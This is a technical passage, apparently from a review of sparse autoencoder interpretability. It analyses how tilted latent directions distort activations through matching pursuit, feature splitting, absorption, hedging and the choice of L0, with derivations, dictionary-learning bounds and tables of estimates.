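Matching pursuit is an older algorithm that picks latents in sequence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use it as the encoder of an SAE. Each step does the following:

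1. Compute the inner product of every latent with the current residual, which at the start is x itself.
2. Choose the latent with the largest inner product, and use that inner product as its activation.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the residual.

For the pair 30° apart with θ = 10°, the first step selects w_1 with an activation of 0.98 z and leaves a residual of 0.17 z. The second step selects w_2 with an activation of only 0.09 z, because w_2 is at 60° to the residual. Reaching the exact fit would now require reducing w_1's activation, but the algorithm selects only latents whose inner product with the residual is positive, and w_1's is now negative. The activation of w_1 therefore stays 44% above its value in the exact two-latent fit, and 0.15 z of x remains for later steps to spread over other latents.

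*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a companion paper from the same group, explains why early activations are not corrected. After each step, the residual is guaranteed to be perpendicular only to the latent just chosen, though the researchers found that it was often nearly perpendicular to the earlier choices too. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit recomputes all the chosen activations after every step. In this example, it would return the exact fit and therefore the full split.

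The results for the different methods are as follows, all as multiples of z.

| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Length of reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit with latent 1 only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.17 |
| One-pass TopK, encoder equal to decoder, two slots | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Best fit with two latents, or orthogonal matching pursuit | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 z | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
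| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

If latent 2 belongs to an absent feature, the correct activations are 1 for latent 1 and 0 for latent 2. Of the methods that fire both latents, matching pursuit comes closest to these values, although it reconstructs x less well than the exact fit or the lasso. Its first activation is inflated only relative to the exact fit, since the feature that is present has a true strength of 1.

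The same behaviour causes a real error when overlapping features are active together. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.5, both have strength 1, and both latents are exact. The latent that matching pursuit picks first gets an activation of 1.5, which includes half of the other feature's strength, and the second gets 0.75. The lasso with a small λ would return values close to 1 for both, as would orthogonal matching pursuit. Good reconstruction does not rule out this error either. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as the features overlapped more, matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the activations but detected the features less accurately.

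### Splits that tilt does not explain

Several latents can also share a feature because the feature has real parts. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes feature splitting as one latent in a small SAE becoming two or more in a larger one. It tests for this with a classifier that may use only a few latents, and counts a split when allowing one more latent raises the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 models, a second latent clearly improved the detection of words starting with L, but hardly changed the result for N.

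This test is better at finding latents that divide a feature's inputs between them than latents that share its strength. When tilt splits a feature between two latents, both tend to fire on the same inputs, so adding the second gives the classifier little new information about whether the feature is present.

Suvorikova and colleagues give an idealised model of the first kind, in which the new latents all have the original latent's decoder direction but each fires on its own portion of the inputs. Their score for how similarly two latents fire runs from 0 to 1. If a latent splits into two halves with equal total squared activation, each half scores 0.71 with the original and 0 with the other half. With tilt, the two latents instead have different directions, and on inputs where only their shared feature is active, the exact fit gives activations in a constant ratio and a score of 1. Over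 all inputs the score would be lower, because each latent may also fire for a feature of its own.

Latents that fire on separate inputs need not correspond to meaningful parts of a feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data with two true components, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two. The same researchers found that in GPT-2 small, a language model, a binary property of a word's position was split between at least ten latents. These latents fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning.

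In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) explains why the training objective produces such latents. For the ideal case, with an L1 penalty, non-negative activations and directions of length one, he shows that in an optimal solution no latent fires only when another one is firing. A general latent for text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, therefore cannot coexist with a latent for digits in base64 that fires only alongside it. The general latent splits into latents for digits, letters and other kinds of base64 text, though the model may still represent the general feature. Dorrell also finds that an extremely wide dictionary ends up with a separate latent for every direction in which the data points lie.

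Sometimes a specific latent takes over a general feature completely instead of sharing it, which researchers call absorption. Suppose that a specific feature appears only together with a general one, that their directions are perpendicular, and that both have strength 1. Two latents aligned exactly with these directions have a total activation of 2. A single latent halfway between them reconstructs the same input with an activation of 1.41, so its L1 penalty is smaller. *C²R* (2026) proves for a two-latent model that TopK, like L1, favours absorption, because using one latent instead of two frees a slot.

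Absorption is an extreme form of angular error, because the specific latent in this example is 45° from its feature. But absorption leaves no residual, and the general latent does not fire where the split formulas predict that both latents would. Shi and colleagues report that in Gemma-2-2B, a latent for words starting with S did not fire on "short", and a latent specific to that word carried the first-letter information instead.

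Curved features are harder to distinguish from tilt, because the same formulas apply to both. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle. The latents spread out around the circle, and each fired on its own arc. Where arcs overlap, two neighbouring latents both fire, and their shares of the activation depend on where the point lies between them. These shares change with the input because the angle θ does, whereas for a tilted latent θ is a fixed error and the shares stay roughly constant.

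In Michaud and colleagues' analysis, a feature with a single direction and a fixed strength gains nothing from more than one latent. On the circle, the loss kept falling slowly through dozens of latents. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped gaining from extra latents early and did not spread many latents across the shape. The paper leaves open how often real SAEs do this, since nobody knows the shapes of the features in a trained network.

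*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows that, in image models, different latents can represent neighbouring patches of the same object, and the expected latent does not fire on some of them. The paper attributes this partly to a training objective that treats every patch separately. Adding a term that encourages similar latents for neighbouring patches improved the recovery of known features in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data.

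Tilt can also produce scattered firing if slots are scarce. Suppose two latents lie 10° to either side of a feature and only one slot is available for it. Their scores are equal, so slight crosstalk from other active features determines which one fires. Across many inputs, or many patches of one object, each latent fires some of the time but never with the other, so separate firing does not rule out angular error.

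## How do feature overlap and the number of active features set the severity?

A language model's activation usually contains dozens of features at once, and each active latent's direction has its own angular error. How these errors combine depends on the number of active features, k, the overlap between directions, and whether the right latents fire. The calculation is simplest when they do.

### Errors when the right latents fire

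Let S be the set of k active features, and suppose that exactly the k matched latents fire. Put the true directions of these features in the columns of a matrix D_S, the learned directions in W_S, and the differences in E_S = W_S − D_S. The activation is then

x = D_S z = W_S z − E_S z.

The least-squares activations are a = W_S⁺ x, where W_S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_S, the matrix that turns any vector into its best-fitting activations. If the learned directions are linearly independent, W_S⁺ W_S is the identity, so

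a − z = −W_S⁺ E_S z.

This formula is exact when there is no noise and no activation would have to be negative. The vector E_S z is the reconstruction error that would result from using the true strengths with the learned directions. Multiplying by W_S⁺ converts it into errors in the activations, and overlap between latents can magnify it in the process.

The coherence μ limits the magnification. The matrix of inner products between the k learned directions has ones on its diagonal and entries of size at most μ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. If that number is positive,

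‖a − z‖ ≤ ‖E_S z‖ / √(1 − (k − 1)μ).

Here μ is the coherence of the learned dictionary, which tilts can raise. If every learned direction is within a distance δ of its true one, the learned coherence is at most the true coherence plus 2δ, a bound that Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *NOODL*, use in their proofs. (For small angles, δ is about θ in radians.)

Overlap distorts activations most when the error points from one latent toward another. Suppose two latents have a cosine of ρ and E_S z has length 0.17 along the difference between their directions. One activation is then too high and the other too low, each by 0.17 / √(2(1 − ρ)), which is 0.13 at ρ = 0.15 and 0.38 at ρ = 0.9. These errors cancel in the sum, so heavily overlapping "dog" and "wolf" latents could have the correct total activation but the wrong split between them.

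### Independent and aligned tilts

When every active feature has unit strength, E_S z is a sum of k vectors, each of length δ. If the tilts are independent and point in random directions, the cross terms nearly cancel and the squared lengths add, so the sum has length about δ√k. If all the tilts point the same way, the lengths add, and the sum has length about δk.

At θ = 10° and k = 34, the two lengths are 1.0 and 5.9. If the true directions are nearly perpendicular, the activation x has a length of about 5.8, so E_S z is 17% as long as x in the first case and slightly longer than x in the second.

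For independent tilts, the activations come out better than these lengths suggest. W_S⁺ responds only to the part of E_S z that lies in the k-dimensional space spanned by the active latents, and a random vector in n dimensions has only about k/n of its squared length there. With random true directions and random tilts, each activation is approximately

a_i = z_i cos θ + noise of typical size sin θ · √((k − 1)/n),

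where the noise term is for unit strengths. For k = 34 and n = 768, the activations are 0.98 ± 0.04 at 10°, and 0.90 ± 0.09 at a cosine of 0.90. If researchers somehow knew which features were active, they could therefore read the strengths fairly accurately from badly tilted latents. Most of the error stays in the residual, where it can make other latents fire.

Aligned tilts damage the activations directly. Let the k true directions be perpendicular, and let every matched latent tilt by θ toward the same direction u, which is perpendicular to all of them. For unit strengths, the least-squares activations are all equal to

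a_i = cos θ / (cos² θ + k sin² θ).

At 10°, the best-fit activation of each latent is 0.98 for k = 1, 0.77 for k = 10 and 0.49 for k = 34. At full strength, the 34 latents would together add 5.9 u to the reconstruction, although x contains no u. The best fit therefore roughly halves their activations, and still leaves 51% of the squared length of x unexplained.

Real tilts probably lie between the independent and aligned cases. Random errors from limited training data should be close to independent. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed too few latents to fire, several latents tilted toward the same feature, a small-scale example of the aligned case.

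### When thresholding finds the active set

In practice, nobody knows S, so an autoencoder has to find it from x. Several dictionary learning results guarantee that an algorithm can do this even when its directions are slightly wrong.

The simplest method is to threshold each latent's own reading. Arora and colleagues again assume strengths of at least C that average to zero. They prove that if μ is at most 1/(2k), the thresholding step alone tolerates errors of order 1/√(log m) in distance, which is more than the order 1/log n that their full learning algorithm tolerates.

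The number of active features does not appear in that tolerance because the proof bounds the leak from all of them together. Feature j leaks into latent i at a rate (w_i − d_i) · d_j. Since w_i − d_i has length δ, it cannot overlap strongly with many nearly perpendicular feature directions at once, so the squares of these rates add up to at most about 4δ², however many features are active. If the feature strengths have random signs, the total leak has a variance of the same order, and the leak stays below C/4 with high probability.

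Feature activations in an SAE don't have random signs, so the leaks could all add up. The total leak from k features of unit strength could then reach about δ√k, even when the directions are perpendicular.

A second lemma by Arora and colleagues allows k to grow almost in proportion to n, up to order n/log n, if the active features are a uniformly random subset and μ is below 1/log² n. The overlaps stay small because a random subset rarely contains many features that all overlap with the same latent.

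Rambhatla and colleagues give a failure probability for the same thresholding step. Under nearly the same assumptions, the set of firing latents and all their signs are correct except with a probability of at most

2m exp(−C² / (c δ²)),

where c is a constant that the theory does not specify. The dependence on δ is very steep. If c and C were both 1 and m were 16,384, the bound would reach 1, and so guarantee nothing, at δ = 0.31, an angle of 18°. At half that distance it would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The thresholds in such a theory are therefore sharp, but without c nobody can say at which angle they fall.

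Activations can be inaccurate even when the correct features fire. The NOODL algorithm first estimates the activations by thresholding, then refines them in repeated steps. The refinement removes the error left by thresholding, so only the error due to wrong directions remains. Rambhatla and colleagues, who proposed NOODL, prove that this remaining error is at most of order √(kδ) for each activation. They also note that when the dictionary error is not negligible, earlier guarantees limit only the total squared error of the activations, and the estimated activations may not be sparse.

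### Tolerances for the lasso and its relatives

*A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli, 2013) proposes a two-stage method whose second stage infers each sample's activations using an approximate dictionary. This stage finds the activations with the smallest L1 norm that reconstruct x to within a set tolerance. Every active strength is +1 or −1, so the method then rounds each activation to the nearest allowed value. It recovers all of them exactly if δ is at most 1/(20k).

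The proof treats the dictionary error as noise added to x. When k features are active, each with strength 1, this noise is the vector E_S z, whose length is at most kδ. A standard theorem on L1 methods limits the total error in the activations to 9 times this length, which is at most 9/20 if δ is at most 1/(20k). Each activation is therefore off by less than a half, so rounding removes all the errors.

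The factor k comes from the aligned case. If the tilts were independent, the noise would have a length of δ√k, and the same argument would require a δ of about 1/(20√k). At k = 34, that raises the tolerated angle from 0.08° to 0.5°. Both angles are far stricter than any cutoff SAE researchers use for a recovered feature. SAE strengths also vary continuously, so rounding could not remove the remaining errors.

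Methods that improve the dictionary iteratively have a similar restriction on their initial error. In *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2013) alternate between finding activations with an L1 method and updating the directions by least squares. They prove that this converges to the true dictionary if the initial error is at most of order 1/k².

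Another approach looks at how close the silent latents are to firing, without assuming anything about how the data arose. In the lasso, a silent latent's margin is the gap between λ and its inner product with the residual. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, compare the lasso solutions for two dictionaries on the same x, of length at most one. If all but s latents have a margin above τ under one dictionary, and the dictionaries differ by at most τ²λ/43, then the latents with that margin also stay silent under the other dictionary.

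Under these conditions, the distance between the two sets of activations is at most 3√s/λ times the difference between the dictionaries, divided by a factor that shrinks when small groups of latents overlap heavily. Mehta and Gray measure the difference between the dictionaries by the spectral norm of E = W − D, which is the most that E can stretch a unit vector. This norm is at least as large as the error δ of any single latent.

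Margins have the advantage of being measurable. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, computed them for learned dictionaries on handwritten digits and small photographs and found them positive for suitable s. But the tolerated tilt is tiny, at most λ³/43, because a margin can never exceed λ. With λ = 0.1, that is 0.001°. Even λ = 1, which would set every latent to zero, gives only 1.3°.

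Mehta and Gray also prove the stronger result that exactly the same latents fire under both dictionaries if the dictionaries are close enough, every active latent has an activation above τ, and every silent one has a margin above τ. The allowed difference between the dictionaries is proportional to τ rather than τ², but it shrinks as the number of active latents grows.

### How the error grows with the perturbation

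A guarantee of exactly the right active set may be unnecessary. Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, instead bound how far the activations can be from their true values. They use the same L1 method as Agarwal and colleagues and measure the dictionary error as a relative perturbation, the spectral norm of the error divided by that of the true dictionary. In the theorem, both norms are taken over only k or 2k directions at a time.

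The theorem requires the squared length of every combination of 2k true directions to be within 41% of the sum of its squared coefficients, or closer if the dictionary error is large. The total error of the activations is then at most a constant times the relative perturbation times the length of x, plus a similar term for noise. This bound grows in proportion to the perturbation, with no sudden jump. Herman and Strohmer also show that least squares with a known active set has a worst-case bound of the same order.

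The constant gets worse as the perturbation grows. In one of the paper's examples, where the squared lengths vary by up to 10%, it rises from 5.5 with an exact dictionary to 9.1 with a relative perturbation of 5%. The theorem's conditions can hold only if the relative perturbation is below 19%, which rules out any dictionary with a latent tilted by more than about 11°. The theorem therefore does not cover latents at the 0.95 and 0.90 cutoffs.

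Herman and Strohmer then simulated the effect. They drew a true dictionary of 512 random Gaussian directions in 128 dimensions, perturbed it with a second Gaussian matrix, and ran the L1 method on noiseless inputs with 1 to 64 active entries. The table gives the average over 100 trials with ten active entries. The angles follow from the perturbation sizes.

| Relative perturbation | Typical angle θ | Relative error of the activations |
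|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° | 0.0097 |
| 0.05 | 2.9° | 0.049 |
| 0.10 | 5.7° | 0.097 |

The relative error was almost exactly equal to the perturbation, and it scaled in roughly the same way for up to about 30 active entries. These results are much better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem probably does not apply to this simulation, because some combinations of 20 random directions in 128 dimensions have nearly double the squared length they should have.

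The known-support formula predicts an even smaller relative error, about 0.03 at a perturbation of 0.10, for least squares on the correct set, because with ten active entries in 128 dimensions only about 8% of the squared length of E_S z lies in the space of the active directions. Much of the remaining error probably comes from the L1 method, which shrinks activations as far as its tolerance for reconstruction error allows. Herman and Strohmer suggest using L1 only to find the active set, then refitting by least squares, but they did not test this.

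### Why worst-case bounds fail at the scale of an SAE

The known-support bound requires (k − 1)μ to be below 1. On SynthSAEBench, with 34 active features (k) and an overlap (μ) of 0.15, this product is about 5, so the square root in the bound is undefined and the bound gives no information. At that overlap, the bound works only up to k = 7. Even if a better dictionary of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions reached the Welch bound of 0.035, the known-support bound would work only up to k = 29, which is fewer than the 34 active features here.

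The other guarantees have the same problem. The table gives the largest tilt under which each one holds and what it requires at k = 34, n = 768 and m = 16,384.

| Result | What it guarantees | Largest tolerated error | At this scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, thresholding | Right latents fire | Order 1/√(log m) | Needs μ ≤ 0.015 |
| Rambhatla and colleagues, thresholding | Right latents and signs | Order 1/√(log m) | Angle depends on an unspecified constant |
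| Agarwal and colleagues, L1 and rounding | Exact strengths of ±1 | 1/(20k) | 0.08° |
| Mehta and Gray, lasso | Silent latents stay silent | τ²λ/43 | At most 0.001° if λ = 0.1 and x has length one |
| Herman and Strohmer, L1 | Error proportional to perturbation | Relative perturbation below 0.19 | Below 11°, if all sets of 68 directions nearly keep their lengths |

No dictionary of this size could meet the requirement in the first row, because 0.015 is below the Welch bound. The limit in the lemma for random active sets, 1/log² n, is 0.023 with natural logarithms, which is also below the Welch bound. These are asymptotic results, meant for dimensions far larger than 768, and the theorems of Arora and colleagues and of Rambhatla and colleagues also assume that m is at most a fixed multiple of n.

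Sulam and colleagues consider bounds based on μ too conservative and recommend the Babel function, the largest total overlap between one direction and any s others. It replaces (k − 1)μ with a sum of actual overlaps, so one unusually close pair no longer determines the whole bound. But for 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the 33 directions that overlap most with a given one have an average absolute cosine of about 0.12 with it. Their total overlap is about 4, which is too large for this bound to guarantee anything either.

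Both measures assume the worst possible active set, in which a feature appears with its 33 closest neighbours. A typical set amplifies errors much less. A matrix of 34 random directions in 768 dimensions has a smallest singular value of about 0.8, so W_S⁺ increases errors in E_S z by a factor of at most about 1.3 when it turns them into activation errors.

Experiments also suggest that the worst-case limits are too pessimistic. Rambhatla and colleagues ran NOODL on artificial data with 1,500 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Their theory limits k to less than about √n, which is 32 here, but the algorithm still recovered the dictionary and the activations with k = 100. It also converged from starting dictionaries further from the true one than the theory allows. However, these data had both positive and negative activations, and NOODL corrected its directions as it ran, whereas a trained SAE's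 angular errors are fixed.

### An average-case estimate

A more useful number for an SAE is the size of the spurious activations to expect when nothing conspires to make them large. Four assumptions make this easy to calculate:

- The true directions and the tilts are random and independent of each other.
- All k active features have a strength of 1.
- Per-sample inference has already found the right k latents and fitted them by least squares.
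- There is no noise.

Each true direction then has a part of length sin θ that its own latent cannot reconstruct. These parts point in independent directions, so together they leave a residual with a length of about sin θ · √k. The inner product of this residual with an unrelated latent is random, with a typical size of sin θ · √(k/n). An SAE has thousands of unrelated latents, and the largest of m such random values is about √(2 ln m) times the typical one. The largest spurious correlation is therefore about

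sin θ · √(2k ln m / n).

The table gives this estimate for n = 768 and m = 16,384.

| Active features k | θ = 5° | θ = 10° | θ = 26° (cosine 0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 34 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

With 34 active features at a tilt of 10°, at least one absent feature's latent matches the residual about as well as it would if the feature were present at a strength of 0.16. At a larger tilt, with a cosine of 0.90, that strength rises to 0.40, and a researcher could easily mistake an activation of that size for a real feature. Both values are slightly too high, because √(2 ln m) overstates the expected maximum by about a tenth at this m.

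Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to a million would raise the estimate by only 19%, though many more latents would come close to the maximum. Doubling k raises the estimate by 41%, and doubling n lowers it by 29%.

The same calculation shows how much of the crosstalk comes from overlap rather than tilt. If each latent is read on its own, as w_i · x, an unrelated latent picks up random overlaps with all 34 active features even when the dictionary is perfect. The largest such reading is about √(2k ln m / n), or 0.93, which is almost as high as the reading of a real feature of strength 1. Per-sample inference subtracts what the active latents explain, which multiplies this crosstalk by sin θ. This leaves no crosstalk with a perfect dictionary and about 44% of it at a cosine of 0.90.

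Random overlaps are as often negative as positive, so the leaks into a typical latent partly cancel even though the strengths are all positive. The sign problem that weakens Arora and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not arise here.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The third assumption is demanding, because the lasso does not fit its active latents by least squares. It shrinks each activation by roughly λ, and this adds a second part to the residual, with a length of about λ√k. Unrelated latents can match this part too. To keep all of them silent, λ must be at least

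sin θ · √(q / (1 − q)), with q = 2k ln m / n.

Here q is 0.86, which gives a λ of 0.43 at 10° and 1.08 at a cosine of 0.90. The second penalty would also silence every real feature of strength 1. These values are sensitive to the approximation because q is close to 1, and a more accurate value for the expected maximum lowers them to about 0.27 and 0.67. With either estimate, the lasso has to miss many weak features to avoid spurious ones. If q were above 1, no λ would silence every unrelated latent, even with a perfect dictionary. In Herman and Strohmer's simulation, q was 0.97 with ten active entries, so their test was about as hard in this respect.

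The strengths of the features also matter, because k in the formula for the residual is, in general, the sum of their squares. If one of the 34 features has a strength of 10 and the others stay at 1, the sum rises from 34 to 133, and the largest spurious correlation at 10° doubles to 0.32. A single very strong feature with a tilted latent can therefore cause more spurious activations than all the other features together.

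In a real model, features that appear together, such as "dog" and "puppy", may also have similar directions. The features in an active set then overlap more than those in a random set, and W_S⁺ magnifies errors more. The estimate also covers only unrelated latents, so it leaves out close neighbours, which can cause splits even with a single active feature.

The estimate changes most if the tilts are not independent. In the example where 34 latents all tilt by 10° toward the same direction, the residual after the best fit has a length of 4.2 instead of 1.0. The largest correlation with an unrelated latent rises from 0.16 to about 0.66, and a latent pointing directly away from the shared direction would reach 2.9.

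## Does it matter which way the error points?

Two latents can both be 10° off from their features' directions and still differ greatly in accuracy. A latent that tilts in a random direction measures its feature almost as well as a perfectly aligned one would, while a latent that tilts toward a second feature also responds every time that feature appears. Training tends to tilt latents toward other features.

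### Random and aimed tilts

In the simplest readout, latent i's reading is w_i · x, so an active feature j of strength 1 adds w_i · d_j to it. If the true directions are random unit vectors in n dimensions, this contribution has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/n, whichever way the unit vector w_i points. Tilting w_i in a direction unrelated to the other features therefore leaves the crosstalk variance at 1/n per active feature. The tilt changes how much each feature adds but not the typical size of the total, and the only loss is that the latent's own signal is multiplied by cos θ.

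With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the total crosstalk is typically about 0.21, with or without a random tilt. A random tilt matters more for per-sample inference, which can subtract the crosstalk due to overlap. The tilt then adds an error that would otherwise be absent.

Suppose w_i tilts toward one feature j, whose direction is perpendicular to d_i. Whenever feature j is active, it adds sin θ times its strength to the projection onto w_i.

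| Angle θ | Signal kept | Typical leak from one feature, random tilt | Leak from feature j, tilt aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 1.00 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 5° | 1.00 | 0.036 | 0.087 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.036 | 0.17 |
| 26° | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.44 |

If a learned direction tilts directly toward another feature, a 2° error leaks about as much of that feature into the reported activation as the typical overlap between two random directions in 768 dimensions. The leak is nearly five times as large at 10°, and twelve times as large when the learned direction has a cosine of 0.90 with the true one.

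An aimed leak is also more consistent than random crosstalk, which comes from a different set of features on each input and so mostly averages out. Over 100 inputs that contain feature j, the average random crosstalk falls from 0.21 to about 0.02, while the leak from a 10° aimed tilt stays at 0.17.

A latent can also tilt toward several features at once. If a 10° tilt points equally toward ten perpendicular features, each leaks in at 5.5% of its strength. If all ten are active at strength 1, the leaks add up to 0.55.

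Random tilts in the learned feature directions come from limited data and noise in training, so more data should shrink them. Tilts toward a particular direction can come from the training objective, in which case more data does not help.

### Too few latents

An SAE's dictionary often has fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) show that the SAE can then lower its squared error by mixing part of a missing feature into the latent of a correlated one. They call this feature hedging.

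The simplest case has two features and one latent. Suppose that feature 1 appears alone with probability P_1 and together with feature 2 with probability P_12, and that feature 2 never appears alone. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The latent's direction is w = cos θ · d_1 + sin θ · d_2, its activation is w · x, and there is no bias. The expected squared error is

P_1 sin² θ + P_12 (cos θ − sin θ)².

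On inputs with feature 1 alone, a small tilt adds an error proportional to θ². On inputs with both features, it removes an error proportional to θ. A small tilt toward feature 2 therefore always lowers the error, and the best angle satisfies

tan 2θ = 2 P_12 / P_1.

If feature 2 accompanies feature 1 a fifth of the time, the best tilt is 13°, which lowers the squared error by about a quarter. The cosine between the latent and feature 1 is still 0.97, so the latent would pass a 0.95 cutoff.

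When feature 2 can also appear alone, the decoder's constant offset (the decoder bias) matters. Let q_1 be the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is, and q_0 the probability when feature 1 is absent. Suppose that the latent fires with the same activation whenever feature 1 is present. Along d_2, the reconstruction can then take only two values, one when the latent fires and one when it is silent. Squared error is smallest when these values equal the averages q_1 and q_0. The bias supplies q_0, and the latent supplies the difference, so

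tan θ = q_1 − q_0.

The latent tilts toward a feature that is positively correlated with the one it tracks, away from a feature that is negatively correlated with it, and not at all if the two are independent. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in toy experiments where they trained SAEs with one latent on two perpendicular features.

| Relation between the features | q_1 | q_0 | Predicted tan θ | What the latent learned |
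|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1 only, while the bias took in 0.2 of feature 2 |
| Feature 2 appears only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | About a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.10 | Some of feature 2, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.10 | A negative amount of feature 2 |

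In the second row, the exact formula for a latent whose activation can vary gives 0.24, which is closer to the trained value.

A strong L1 penalty removed the mixing only in the third row. There, a latent that tilts toward feature 2 also fires when feature 2 is alone, which raises the penalty. In the second row feature 2 is never alone, and in the fourth the tilt makes the latent fire less, so the penalty does not discourage the tilt in either case. When the SAE had a second latent, it learned both correlated features correctly, whether the correlation was positive or negative.

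Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should remove that part from the old one. They added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training both these SAEs and copies without the new latents. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved within the space spanned by the new ones, and subtracted the same measurement for random directions.

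On Gemma-2-2B, measured hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the SAEs got wider but did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. In one case, a new latent fired on code that links stylesheets to web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

This is good evidence that neighbouring features mix, but it does not measure the angular error. Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because activations don't spread evenly through the space. Ordinary drift in training may therefore move old latents along new ones more than along random directions.

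### Too few or too many active latents

Even a wide enough dictionary can hedge if too few of its latents can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 slightly below the true number of active features caused correlated features to mix.

The reason is similar to the two-feature case. Suppose that perpendicular features i and j are both active, but only latent i can fire. If it leans toward feature j with tan θ = ε, the squared error is

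(z_j − ε z_i)² / (1 + ε²).

At ε = 0 the slope of the squared error is −2 z_i z_j, so a small tilt reduces the error in proportion to ε. On inputs where feature j is absent or has its own latent firing, the tilt increases the error only in proportion to ε². Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the squared error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE has slots.

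The paper's proof leaves out biases and always implies a tilt toward the other feature, because z_i z_j is positive. In its experiments, however, uncorrelated features did not mix at all, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The paper attributes the sign of the mixing to the correlation, but this does not follow from the proof. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average amount of each missing feature, leaving the latents to correct only for correlations.

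The mixing increased as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further below its true value. In the five-feature toy model, where two features are active on average, the latents barely resembled the true features once L0 dropped below 1.7.

The larger toy model has 50 features with random positive and negative correlations. The most common feature is active on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. When L0 was 5 instead of 11, the latents for common features were the worst. Raising L0 to 18 harmed the latents less. An SAE with more active latents than it needs can reconstruct x in several ways, so squared error no longer favors the true directions, but it doesn't penalize them either.

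Negative correlations may matter most in language, where many topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could include a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear in the same text.

### Overlap as a warning sign

Latents that tilt toward the same feature become more similar to each other. If two latents for perpendicular features both tilt by θ toward the same third feature, their directions have a cosine of sin² θ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose using the decoder pairwise cosine, the average of |w_i · w_j| over all pairs of latents, to detect a wrong L0.

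In the 50-feature toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed near 11 when the features were squeezed into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. Even at that L0, the latents mixed in features that had no latent of their own, so a minimum shows the best L0 for a given dictionary size but doesn't guarantee correct directions.

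The measure is not very sensitive to small tilts, because sin² θ is small. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent leaned 10° toward the same feature, the average would rise to about 0.032, but a 5° lean would raise it only to 0.018. If only a tenth of the latents shared the lean, 1% of pairs would be affected. Independent random tilts would not change the average.

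On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0. At layer 5, the average cosine rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200 and was nearly flat over a wide range above that. At layer 12, it was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Classifying labelled text with a few latents also worked best at an L0 of about 200, which independently supports the measure. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

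They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. A single correct L0 may not exist, because the best firing threshold can differ between latents. At layer 12, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others.

### Absorption

Absorption is a third kind of angular error in a particular direction. It occurs when a specific feature (the child) implies a general one (the parent), as "short" implies "starts with S", and the child's latent takes over the parent feature.

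Unlike hedging, absorption happens when both features have latents. Let the parent and child have perpendicular directions d_p and d_c, and let the child latent lean toward the parent by θ. If the parent latent's decoder is exactly right, the activations that rebuild x are

a_c = z_c / cos θ

a_p = z_p − z_c tan θ.

The same formulas applied earlier, when a tilted "dog" latent hid a weak cat. In absorption, the sparsity penalty favours even a partial tilt. When both strengths are 1, the activations add up to 1/cos θ + 1 − tan θ. This sum falls steadily from 2 at 0° to 1.70 at 20°, and keeps falling until the parent latent goes silent at 45°. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, so the tilt doesn't increase the squared error.

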